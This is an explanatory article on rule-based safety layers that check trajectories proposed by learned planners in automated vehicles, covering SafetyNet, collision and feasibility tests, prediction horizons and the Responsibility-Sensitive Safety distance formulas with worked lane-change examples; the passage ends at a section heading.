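# Rule-based safety checks on the trajectories of automated vehicles

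## How an automated car decides where to drive, and where a rule-based check fits

An automated vehicle drives by repeatedly choosing a trajectory, which specifies where the vehicle will be and how fast it will be moving at each moment of the next few seconds. In many recent systems, a neural network trained on recorded driving chooses the trajectory. A neural network that outputs a trajectory or a driving command is called a learned planner. A rule-based safety check is additional software that tests the network's choice against explicit rules of physics and traffic before the vehicle acts on it. Typical rules set a minimum distance to the vehicle ahead, limit how sharply the car may steer at a given speed, or forbid it to enter a junction on a red light. Engineers call the automated vehicle the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users.

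Unlike hand-written driving programs, learned planners get better with more data, but they also make mistakes that a human driver would find hard to understand. Some of these mistakes break rules that can be stated in one sentence. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lists three made by networks with strong benchmark scores: running a red light, braking too late behind another vehicle and entering a pedestrian crossing unsafely.

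### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally built the driving system as a chain of modules. A perception module takes readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and turns them into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. A prediction module estimates where those objects will go, and a planning module chooses a trajectory for the ego vehicle. Finally, a control module converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

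A lane change illustrates this chain (the figures are invented). The ego vehicle, which is 5 metres long, is driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway and catching up with a slow lorry. In the left lane, a van and a car behind it are travelling at the same speed as the ego vehicle, with a 65-metre gap between them. Perception detects the lorry, the van and the car. Prediction estimates that the van and the car will hold their speed. The planner proposes moving left into the gap over the next six seconds, ending 15 metres behind the van and 45 metres ahead of the car.

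The chain is easy to inspect because each module has its own task and typical errors. Its weakness is in the connections between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of research up to June 2026, that a perception module may score well on object detection in ways that matter little for planning, and that a planner that receives only a list of objects loses whatever else the sensors picked up. End-to-end systems are meant to address these problems. In the narrowest sense, the term means a single network that maps camera images directly to a steering command. Guan and colleagues use it more broadly for any system that learns to map driving inputs to driving outputs, with the final driving action, trajectory or plan as its objective.

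On that definition, an end-to-end system can keep a good deal of internal structure. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi operator Waymo, training signals flow through the company's whole model, but the model also outputs objects and elements of the road layout in explicit form, partly so that other software can validate its behaviour during the drive. These outputs matter for any rule about distance, because checking a trajectory for collisions also requires the positions of other objects, such as the van.

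### Why most networks still output a trajectory

A network could skip the trajectory and output steering and throttle directly, as early ones did. Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research, as much for training and scoring as for safety. Developers can use trajectories from driving logs as training examples and can score a proposed trajectory for progress, comfort and closeness to other traffic. Steering and throttle commands alone are harder to judge, because the same turn of the wheel has different consequences at different speeds.

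Planners output trajectories in different formats. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an early road-tested combination of a learned planner with rules, used a series of states at equal time steps. Each state held the vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration, path curvature and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). TransFuser++, a widely used research network, predicts ten points along the path, one metre apart, and a target speed. A small conventional controller turns these into pedal and steering commands.

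Either way, the plan exists as a handful of numbers before the car carries it out. Rules can act on those numbers without access to the network's inner workings. They can also act one step later, on the command, as the guard of Patiño Idarraga and colleagues does, but even that guard uses the network's planned path to determine which obstacles are in the way.

### Pass, correct or replace

A component called the checker tests the proposal while the car drives. Suppose its rule for the lane change requires the ego vehicle to be able to stop behind the van even if the van suddenly brakes as hard as it can. If both vehicles brake equally hard and the ego vehicle takes one second to respond, it covers 25 metres in that second and so needs at least that much room. The proposal leaves 15 metres, so the checker rejects it.

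The rule is based on a safety envelope, the set of situations from which the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision, under stated assumptions about what others will do. The envelope depends heavily on those assumptions. With a response time of half a second, the required distance would shrink to 12.5 metres, and the same lane change would lie inside the envelope. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, is the best-known attempt to set such distances by formula.

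The safety layer consists of the checker together with whatever deals with a rejected proposal. It has three possible outcomes:

- It passes the proposal. Had the planner aimed for a spot 30 metres behind the van, the car would simply have carried out the manoeuvre.
- It corrects the proposal. The smallest change that satisfies the rule is to slow slightly during the lane change and end 25 metres behind the van, which still leaves 35 metres to the car behind.
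- It replaces the proposal. The ego vehicle stays in its lane and slows down behind the lorry. The simpler planner or stored manoeuvre that supplies this alternative is the fallback, which some manufacturers build as a second driving system running in parallel.

It is a false intervention when the layer blocks a safe lane change, and a missed intervention when it lets a dangerous one through.

SafetyNet either passed or replaced each trajectory its network produced. The trajectory had to stay within the vehicle's physical limits. It had to obey stop signs, red lights and right of way, and stay on the drivable surface. It also had to keep minimum margins in distance and time from the predicted positions of other road users. The car drove any trajectory that passed these tests. Otherwise, the system generated simple alternatives along the lanes, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or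 making an emergency stop, ran the same tests on them, and took the one closest to the network's original plan.

In simulation this cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per thousand miles. The count was strict, since passing within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or road edge counted as a collision. Even so, the planner alone collided about every eleven miles, which left the safety layer many collisions that were easy to prevent. The 95% figure therefore cannot be applied to a planner that is already good. Because the car drove more cautiously, episodes in which it fell well behind the pace of the recorded human driver rose by 29.5%. On more than 150 miles of public roads in San Francisco, with safety drivers on board, the fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time.

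Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built a guard that corrects unsafe driving commands. Five rules each set a limit on throttle and brake or on steering, and the guard moves an unsafe command to the nearest one that satisfies them all. The team tested an unmodified network with and without the guard on simulated routes with rare hazards in unfamiliar form. With the guard, the share of routes completed cleanly rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and the share with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, but infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. The guard can only restrict the network's options, so a slightly worse overall driving score on familiar versions of the same hazards is roughly what one would expect, and the score fell from 90.2 to 86.7.

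Such a guard would probably handle the van well, since the remedy is to slow down. It would not protect against the car behind, because none of the five rules covers a vehicle approaching from the rear in the target lane. In some situations, no small correction exists. When the network in these tests steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could find no acceptable command close to the network's and stopped the car.

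A full replacement needs a planner that can produce a different manoeuvre. Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, paired TransFuser++ with a conventional planner that computes its trajectory by optimisation. A component between the two scores the network's path for risk, using rules such as those on right of way and lane markings, and switches control to the conventional planner when necessary. Collisions fell by 89% compared with the network alone. The researchers tested variations on a vehicle running a red light, which they chose to be unfamiliar to the network. They also gave the checking component some facts directly from the simulator that a real car would have to estimate, including the speeds of other vehicles and which of them were emergency vehicles.

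### Planner costs, training penalties and emergency braking

Rules turn up in other parts of an automated car too, and not all of them amount to a check.

Many conventional planners include rules as penalties. The planner generates candidate trajectories, adds up each one's penalties for discomfort, delay, closeness to other vehicles and so on, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. A short distance to the van then counts against the lane change, but the time saved by overtaking the lorry may outweigh it. A checker does not weigh safety against time saved. Janssen and colleagues also compute a numerical score, but they deliberately left out comfort and progress so that a trajectory cannot pass the check by being quick. Vitelli and colleagues favour keeping safety limits separate for a practical reason, which is that balancing comfort, safety and progress across every driving situation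 takes a great deal of tuning, whereas a few hard limits, such as not hitting things, take far less engineering.

Developers can also apply rules only during training. They add a penalty whenever the network's trajectory comes too close to another vehicle or leaves the road, and the network learns to produce such trajectories less often. VAD, an influential end-to-end planner from 2023, works this way. Its planning constraints are terms in the training objective, and *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that nothing enforces them once the network is in use. A network trained this way might propose the 15-metre gap less often, but the car would still take the gap whenever the network proposed it.

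Automatic emergency braking is the system most similar to a rule-based check, because it acts while the car drives and can overrule whoever is driving, but it has a different trigger. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) describes systems that, at the time, braked when the time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, dropped to between one and two seconds. If two cars travel at the same speed, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, however small the distance. The three Mobileye researchers calculate that a car doing 36 km/h could follow 3 centimetres behind a slightly slower one without triggering the brakes.

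Emergency braking would therefore not activate for the 15-metre gap in the lane change. If the van then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the time to collision falls to two seconds after about 0.8 seconds. But at 25 metres per second, a 15-metre gap allows a delay of only 0.6 seconds if both vehicles brake equally hard, so the ego vehicle hits the van, though at a lower speed than it would have without the system. A checker with the one-second rule would have rejected the gap before the manoeuvre began.

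Manufacturers tune these systems to act only when a collision looks nearly certain, because sudden full braking for an obstacle that is not there can cause a crash from behind. They accept that the systems will miss some collisions as a result. Even so, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, in which cars with forward-collision warning and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. Mobileye had an interest in the comparison because it was proposing its own system, which would brake earlier and more gently, but the arithmetic about closing speed holds regardless.

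### Measured gains and missing guarantees

Companies now describe safety layers as part of their products. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law and blocks those that fail. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so it is not purely a set of written rules. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, gave part of the reason in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the largest models still hallucinate. Kani, of the chip maker NVIDIA, describes the Mercedes-Benz CLA's software in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* as an end-to-end system with a "parallel classical safety stack".

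Public evidence for what such layers achieve comes mostly from tests. Guan and colleagues find that papers on end-to-end driving typically report fewer collisions or better benchmark scores, and that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system will satisfy a stated property, is much less developed for networks of this size. Their survey covers published work and excludes proprietary systems with too little technical detail to compare, so it may understate what companies have done internally.

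They see a layer around the network as a likely part of any practical system, but warn that it can hide a planner's weaknesses from its developers or leave the car stuck. So they want researchers to publish what triggers the layer, how often it intervenes, and how much it reduces progress and comfort. SafetyNet's 7.9% is one such figure, but neither of the two Waymo posts gives one.

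## Checking one planned trajectory for collisions

The simplest kind of checker plays the planned trajectory forward in time and tests whether the ego vehicle would touch anything on the way. It repeats the same steps for every new plan, often ten times a second:

1. Sample the trajectory at regular intervals, for example every tenth of a second.
2. Place the ego vehicle's outline, usually a rectangle, at the planned position and heading for each sample.
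3. Place the outlines of other road users at their predicted positions for the same moments.
4. Test the outlines for overlap, with a margin around them.
5. Test whether the tyres, engine, brakes and steering can produce the planned motion.
6. Test whether the plan arrived on time.
7. Pass the plan if it survives every test, and otherwise correct or replace it.

TU Darmstadt gives a similar list for PRORETA 5, a research project with the supplier Continental that built an automated car for narrow city streets. The car's trajectory check had four tasks: testing the sensor data for plausibility, testing the plan against the limits of the car's driving dynamics, identifying objects that might come critically close to the planned path, and calculating an emergency trajectory if necessary. The sensor data need their own test because an overlap test can only find collisions with the objects it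 is given. The emergency trajectory was normally a stop along the path. This is reasonable on streets with a 30 km/h limit, where a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres.

### Outlines, samples and margins

The faster the car, the shorter the sampling interval has to be. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers 12.5 metres in half a second. At that interval, a 5-metre outline leaves 7.5 metres of road untested between positions, and the test would miss a person standing there. With samples every tenth of a second, the outline advances 2.5 metres at a time, so successive outlines overlap. The corners of two vehicles on crossing paths could still hit each other between samples. The margin has to cover such cases, as well as errors in the measured positions and small differences between the car's planned and actual paths.

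Two rectangles don't overlap if and only if a straight line parallel to a side of one of them can pass between them, so the overlap test has to try at most four directions. Most of the computing time is due to the number of pairs to test, since fifty samples and thirty objects already make 1,500 pairs.

The checker in *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) saves computation by examining the rectangles only if the distance between the two vehicles is less than 5 metres. Distance alone would wrongly flag ordinary oncoming cars in the next lane as collisions. The threshold also has to be large enough for the longest vehicles, since the front of a 12-metre lorry is 6 metres from its centre.

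The same team has a method for when no reliable list of objects is available. It uses a grid map, which divides the surroundings into small cells and marks each as free or occupied. The software represents the car's outline as a row of equal discs. It enlarges every occupied area by the radius of a disc, then only has to test whether the centre of each disc lies in a free cell. The grid contains no speeds, so this test treats another moving car as if it were parked.

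### Whether the car can follow the plan, and whether the plan is late

A trajectory without overlaps is of little use if the car cannot drive it. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, give explicit limits for a checker that they developed at the Technical University of Munich. One concerns curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the curve:

|κ| ≤ tan(δ_max) / L

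Here δ_max is the largest steering angle and L is the wheelbase. For a steering angle of 35 degrees and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, the curvature limit is 0.25 per metre, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of 4 metres. The limit on forward acceleration is constant at low speed. Above a certain speed, it falls in proportion to 1/v, as it does for an engine of fixed power. There are also limits on how quickly the curvature may change and how quickly the car may turn.

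Steering geometry is a weak restriction at high speed. The sideways acceleration in a curve is v²κ, where v is the speed and κ the curvature, so driving the circle of 4-metre radius at 25 metres per second would require 156 metres per second squared. If the tyres can supply 8 metres per second squared, the tightest curve at that speed has a radius of 78 metres. The Munich prototype includes sideways acceleration in a comfort score but not among its hard limits. Vitelli and colleagues set a hard limit on it in SafetyNet and obtained their bounds from tests with the real vehicle.

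A replacement trajectory needs the same test as the one it replaces. Janssen and colleagues reported an 89% reduction in collisions with other vehicles, from 48 to 5 in 160 simulated runs. In seven runs, however, the car avoided the other vehicle but hit a tree or fence, because the conventional planner's path required a sharper turn than the car could make at that moment. Including these, collisions fell from 48 to 12, a 75% reduction.

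Even a good plan can arrive too late, so the Munich checker also reports a fault if the time since the last valid trajectory arrived exceeds a maximum. Moller and colleagues cite 100 milliseconds as a benchmark for the response time of automated vehicles, compared with 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for human drivers. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 2.5 metres in 100 milliseconds.

Dehler and colleagues allow no more than 100 milliseconds between plans and require the data to be no more than 50 milliseconds old on arrival. Without the second limit, a plan could arrive on time but describe the traffic of half a second earlier.

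If the planner misses its deadline, the car still needs a trajectory to follow. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes three options: the latest safe result from the unfinished calculation, the rest of the previous plan, or a separately calculated trajectory that stops the car.

### Time to collision

Many checkers also calculate the time to collision, which triggered the emergency braking systems described earlier. This is the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction. Dividing the gap by the closing speed gives the right answer only for two vehicles in the same lane, but a computer can handle other cases by moving the road users' outlines forward until they overlap. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) does this over at most three seconds, with the ego vehicle at constant velocity, and uses the result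 to rank plans that have already passed a collision check.

The measure is quick to compute and easy to understand, but it misses a good deal, including the 15-metre gap in the lane change, which emergency braking misses for the same reason. SafetyNet therefore also checked the time headway, the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Fifteen metres at 25 metres per second is a headway of 0.6 seconds, and Vitelli and colleagues counted anything below one second as a close call in their simulations.

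Time to collision also does not account for the car's stopping distance. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the time to collision is two seconds. At 10 metres per second, the car is 20 metres from the obstacle and needs about 8 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 25 metres per second, it is 50 metres away but needs about 52 metres with the same braking, so it cannot stop in time.

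### Which future to test against

The overlap test needs predicted positions for all other road users, and its result can depend entirely on how the software predicts them. Suppose the ego vehicle has completed the lane change and is 15 metres behind the van. Both are travelling at 25 metres per second, and the ego vehicle's planned trajectory keeps that speed for the next four seconds.

The most likely prediction is that the van also holds its speed, so the gap stays at 15 metres and the plan passes. Checking against one prediction takes little computation and rarely causes a false intervention, but it offers no protection when another road user does something less likely. SafetyNet failed this way in simulation. Its last accepted trajectory had brought the car close to the line dividing it from oncoming traffic, and when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, the fallback could no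 longer keep a comfortable distance.

A prediction network can instead output several possible futures, each with a probability. It might give a 5% probability that the van brakes at 3 metres per second squared, in which case the ego vehicle would hit it after 3.2 seconds. Engineers choose the probability below which the check ignores a future, so this plan would pass with a cut-off of 10% but fail with a cut-off of 1%. The network learns its probabilities from recorded traffic, which contains few examples of the rare behaviour that a safety check is supposed to catch.

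Worst-case prediction covers everything that nearby objects could do within assumed physical limits, without assigning probabilities. In *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving*, Dinh, Romano and colleagues (2021) calculate the worst-case position and speed of every nearby object for each point on the trajectory, using assumed limits on speed, acceleration and braking.

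If the van can brake at 8 metres per second squared, contact occurs after 1.9 seconds and a plain overlap test rejects the plan. The test would also reject the same plan with a gap of 40 metres, because the van would stop after 39 metres and the ego vehicle, still travelling at 25 metres per second, would reach it after 3.2 seconds. A sensible planner would brake before then, so a useful worst-case check has to allow for the ego vehicle's ability to brake.

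### The horizon problem

A check also has to extend far enough into the future. At 25 metres per second, a checker with a two-second horizon covers only the next 50 metres. If there is a stationary obstacle on the road, the checker first rejects a plan to continue at this speed when the obstacle is 50 metres away. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes 52 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at about 5 metres per second (18 km/h), even if the brakes act at once. With a delay of half a second, it hits at about 13 metres per second (48 km/h).

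The distance that a check covers grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with its square:

| Speed | Covered in 2 seconds | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Braking distance at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 m | 8 m | 13 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 40 m | 33 m | 50 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 50 m | 52 m | 78 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 60 m | 75 m | 113 m |

A check over a time horizon T covers the braking distance of a car at speed v only if vT is at least v²/2a, or v ≤ 2aT, where a is the car's deceleration. With braking at 6 m/s², a two-second horizon is long enough up to 24 m/s, before allowing for any delay. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 16 m/s.

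Janssen and colleagues' system has a related limitation. The network's planned path extends only 12.5 metres ahead, so the check covers less time as the car speeds up. At 15 metres per second, the highest speed in the simulations, the car travels 12.5 metres in less than a second. Even with the assumed maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, it would need 14 metres to stop, which is longer than the planned path.

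A longer horizon helps, but predictions of other road users' movements become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Dehler and colleagues instead tie the length of some of their checks to the braking distance. When they have only current positions and no tracked speeds, they normally check the trajectory over the distance the car would need for an emergency stop.

The general remedy is to require that a plan end in a state from which the car can still stop. The checker can append a full-braking manoeuvre to the trajectory and run the same overlap test on it. For a two-second plan at 25 metres per second, the car needs 102 metres of clear road, 50 for driving and 52 for braking. If a new plan arrives every tenth of a second, a less restrictive test is enough. The checker tests only the 2.5 metres that the car will drive before the next decision and the braking manoeuvre that follows,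 about 55 metres in total. If the next plan fails the test, the car carries out the braking manoeuvre that has already passed. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses this approach, with worst-case predictions of other road users.

An emergency stop that begins only after a trajectory is rejected gives less assurance of avoiding a collision. In *Mosaic*, the stop is a straight-line deceleration that does not have to pass the collision check. *AutoAgent0* (2026) verifies recovery manoeuvres before driving them and brakes if none passes. According to its documentation, this braking lacks the assurance of a verified plan. Braking is usually the best choice at that point, but the car may not have enough room to stop.

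### SafetyNet in detail

SafetyNet combined most of these tests. Its learned planner was trained on 300 hours of human driving. The rule-based layer drew the predicted positions of other road users onto a grid and checked whether they overlapped the ego vehicle's planned positions.

Collisions fell by 95%, and close calls in simulation fell by 40%, from 74.5 to 45.0 per thousand miles. A close call meant passing within 25 centimetres of another road user, having a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, or having a headway below one second. Uncomfortably abrupt braking fell by 92%, so the safety layer did not achieve these results through constant emergency stops.

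The most common reasons for replacing a trajectory in simulation included leaving the drivable surface and touching the predicted position of another road user. Vitelli and colleagues examined the cases by hand and found that the network took corners too tightly and did not sufficiently account for the size of large vehicles. In one example, it would have hit a bus. An overlap test is well suited to such errors because the object list already contains the bus's dimensions.

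With the layer on, collisions stayed close to zero even for networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. The team concluded that developers could safely deploy immature planners with the layer. The simulation does not fully support this conclusion, because the other vehicles in it could slow down to avoid a collision. Most of the remaining errors occurred either because the layer set no minimum distance to lane boundaries or because it did not fully account for uncertainty in the predictions.

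### Prototypes from 2025 and 2026

*Mosaic* provides the clearest recent measurement of what a simple collision check contributes. The system, developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, combines a largely learned planner with a rule-based one. It applies the same check to every trajectory, looking for collisions within two seconds on the assumption that other road users keep their velocity. It then picks the better of the trajectories that pass, or brakes at 8 metres per second squared if neither does.

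Le Large and colleagues tested the check on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. The ego vehicle caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. The team attributed ten of the 16 to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that began immediately before an unavoidable crash, and two to errors in assigning blame. The remaining four resulted from the constant-velocity prediction and from noise in the perceived positions.

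The car rarely had to make an emergency stop. At least one planner failed the check in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the other planner usually had an acceptable alternative. Each planner's original collision check acted only below 5 metres per second and braked about half as hard as the new one. Running on its own with its original check, each planner caused 25 collisions. With the new check and stronger braking, the largely learned planner caused 15 and the rule-based one caused 17. The researchers introduced both changes together, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from checking at all speeds and how much from braking harder.

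Moller and colleagues studied whether a checker can run reliably on the modest processors that car makers use for safety functions. On an 800 MHz automotive chip, one evaluation took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. A desktop computer averaged 0.17 milliseconds, but its slowest evaluation took 1.53, and the slowest case matters more than the average for a component with a deadline. These times do not include a collision check, which the team left out because of the chip's limited computing power. The tests used prerecorded trajectories. When the team inserted artificial gaps between plans, the checker detected them and logged warnings, but it had no fallback to activate.

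The 2021 prototype by Dinh and colleagues gives a better idea of how much computing time it takes to include traffic. On an automotive microcontroller, it checked a one-second trajectory against 30 obstacles in about 15 milliseconds and a five-second trajectory in less than 40. The time rose in proportion to the number of obstacles. Both times fit into a 100-millisecond cycle, but the simulator supplied exact positions, and the team did not report how many dangerous plans the checker caught.

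Dehler and colleagues tested a checker for data from an untrusted roadside server. Their simulated car can hand over object tracking and planning to the server to save energy, and it checks the results it gets back. They attacked the server in three ways, with ten runs each. Without checks on the content of the data, the car crashed or failed to reach its destination in all ten runs when the planner received the wrong map, in nine when the list of tracked objects was empty, and in five when the list contained objects that did not exist. With these checks, the car reached its destination without crashing in every run.

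In further runs with random attacks, the overlap test against tracked objects found 15 problems in 216 checks, and the comparison of trajectories with the map found 3 in 582. These attacks produced gross errors, such as a route along the wrong road, and the car could always switch to its own planner, which the team assumed to be safe. The checks added little computing load. The software that manages the handover used 2.30% of one processor core with them and 2.13% without. In the runs that measured this load, the checks also reduced the time that remote planning was active from 105 seconds to 55, partly because each alarm blocked the server for ten seconds. The researchers mention no attacks in those runs.

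## Safe distances and required responses: the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) checks whether a situation is safe in the worst case within assumed limits, but it accounts for the ego vehicle's own braking. It consists of formulas for safe distances and a "proper response", a set of acceleration limits that a vehicle must obey whenever a distance is too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed the model at Mobileye and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS works with any planner, learned or hand-written, because it restricts only how the vehicle moves.

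### Why absolute safety is impossible

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with one car ahead, one behind and one on each side. If the cars on both sides steer towards it, it cannot avoid a collision by braking, accelerating or swerving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it, and the ego vehicle has no such action in this position. Ordinary motorway traffic produces this position all the time, so a car could avoid it only by not driving.

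The Mobileye researchers therefore chose a weaker goal. The ego vehicle should never cause a crash and should be careful enough to compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They took this idea of reasonableness from the duty of care in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, but it does not specify a distance in metres. RSS turns one interpretation of the duty into formulas.

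A safety formula can be too cautious to be useful. If a lane change were acceptable only when nobody else had to slow down, the car would get stuck in dense traffic. A formula can also fail by allowing an action that looks harmless but leads to an unavoidable crash several seconds later. The researchers designed RSS so that they could prove such delayed effects do not occur.

Five common-sense rules underlie the formulas:

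1. Do not hit the vehicle in front.
2. Leave others enough room when you cut in.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when someone else fails to give it.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) compares these rules to contracts between road users. Each vehicle must follow them, and in return it may assume in its planning that the others do too.

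### The safe following distance

For the first rule, the worst case within the model is that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The ego vehicle does not react during its response time and may even be accelerating. After that, it brakes until it stops, normally less hard than the leader. The safe distance is the ego vehicle's total stopping distance minus the leader's:

d_min = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b_ego) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

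Here v and v_lead are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the leader, ρ is the response time and a is the highest acceleration during that time. The ego vehicle then brakes at b_ego or more, and the leader at no more than b_lead. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 m/s². The ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

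| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Distance at the current speed before the brakes act | 15.0 m |
| aρ²/2 | Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.3 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b_ego) | Braking distance from the increased speed of 31 m/s | 120.1 m |
| v_lead²/(2b_lead) | Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.3 m |
| d_min | Safe distance | 79.1 m |

Most of the 79 metres comes from assuming that the ego vehicle brakes half as hard as the leader. If the ego vehicle also braked at 8 metres per second squared, 19 metres would be enough. The guarantee depends on these values, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set them.

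The one-second rule in the lane-change example is a special case of the formula, which reduces to vρ when speeds and braking are equal and there is no acceleration. At 25 metres per second, the one-second rule requires a distance of 25 metres, while the formula with the values in the table requires 58 metres.

German traffic law contains the same idea without the numbers. It requires a distance from the vehicle ahead "large enough that one can stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly". *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks manoeuvres chosen by a language model, translates this requirement into a formula like the one above but leaves out the acceleration during the response time. With the values in the table, its formula gives 71 metres. Including the acceleration adds 8 metres, almost all because the car has to brake from 31 metres per second instead of 30.

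Comparing the stopping points is enough only if the cars cannot touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the comparison is enough when the leader brakes harder than the ego vehicle. The gap grows while the leader is faster. Once the speeds are equal, the leader slows down more quickly, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end. In the example, the leader stops after 3.75 seconds and 56 metres. The ego vehicle stops after 8.25 seconds and 135 metres, just short of the leader's rear bumper if it started slightly more than 79.1 metres behind.

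The formula uses only current positions and speeds and the assumed limits. Hasuo considers this the main feature of an RSS rule, because it reduces a question about future safety to a condition that a computer can check immediately. The formula avoids the horizon problem because it covers the whole stop at any speed. However, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) emphasise in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the current positions and speeds must be correct.

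### The proper response, and why it prevents a rear-end collision

On a single-lane road, RSS classifies a situation as dangerous when the distance between two vehicles is shorter than d_min, even if a crash is not imminent. At 30 metres per second and a distance of 78 metres, for example, RSS already classifies the situation as dangerous, although an observer would see nothing unusual.

The proper response for the vehicle behind has three parts:

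- During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than a.
- After that, it must brake by at least b_ego until the distance is safe again or it has stopped.
- If it is stationary and the situation is dangerous, it must not start moving.

The vehicle in front may not brake harder than b_lead, but it has no duty to speed up or make room. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies RSS with software, describes the model as a control envelope. A vehicle at a safe distance may accelerate and brake freely within its limits, but a vehicle that is too close must follow the prescribed response.

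Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle obeying these limits never hits the one ahead. The proof divides the drive into periods, each of which begins at a moment when the distance is safe:

1. When the ego vehicle first starts to move, the distance is safe, because the proper response forbids it to start otherwise. It cannot have hit anyone from behind before then.
2. Suppose the distance is safe at some later moment and there has been no collision so far. If the distance stays safe from then on, there will be no collision, because two cars have to pass through a dangerous situation before they can touch.
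3. If the distance does become unsafe, the ego vehicle begins its proper response at that moment. The gap is then just at the limit, which is enough for the ego vehicle to stop even if the leader brakes at b_lead.
4. The dangerous period ends in one of two ways. If the distance becomes safe again, the argument returns to step 2. If the ego vehicle stops, it waits until the distance is safe, and the argument returns to step 2 when it drives off.

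No collision can happen in any of these periods, so none can happen during the whole drive. The proof assumes that the leader never brakes harder than b_lead and never drives backwards. It also assumes that the ego vehicle can brake at b_ego, which may not be possible on ice.

Step 3 also requires the ego vehicle to detect an unsafe distance as soon as it arises. If another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the distance drops at once from safe to far too short, and braking at b_ego may not prevent a collision. RSS handles this case by considering the other car's sideways movement.

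A safety layer can use the required response directly as a limit on the planner's command. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues derive one of their guard's limits on throttle and brake from the RSS stopping distance. The guard checks only for obstacles on the network's planned path, so it avoids the false interventions that cars parked at the kerb and oncoming traffic in bends would trigger if it checked a fixed box in front of the car.

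### Many vehicles at once

An automated car in traffic has to respond properly to dozens of road users. RSS pairs the ego vehicle with each of them separately and calculates a limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration for each pair. Meeting the strictest limit satisfies all the others.

Suppose the distance to the van ahead is unsafe, so the ego vehicle must brake by at least 4 metres per second squared. A second vehicle is merging from a slip road, and the distance to it has just become safe again after a dangerous moment, so the ego vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. Braking at 4 metres per second squared satisfies both limits. With thirty vehicles, the checker makes thirty comparisons and need not consider combinations of vehicles.

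This works because the limits all act in the same direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that it would no longer work if RSS also required a car to speed up slightly when someone approaches fast from behind. With a braking van ahead and a fast car behind, the ego vehicle would have to slow down and speed up at the same time. The checker would then need to evaluate all the vehicles together, which requires far more computation and a different proof.

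The ego vehicle's one duty towards the car behind is to brake no harder than b_lead. In the example, b_lead is 8 metres per second squared and the ego vehicle must brake at 4 or more for the van, so it can meet both duties.

### Sideways distance and cutting in

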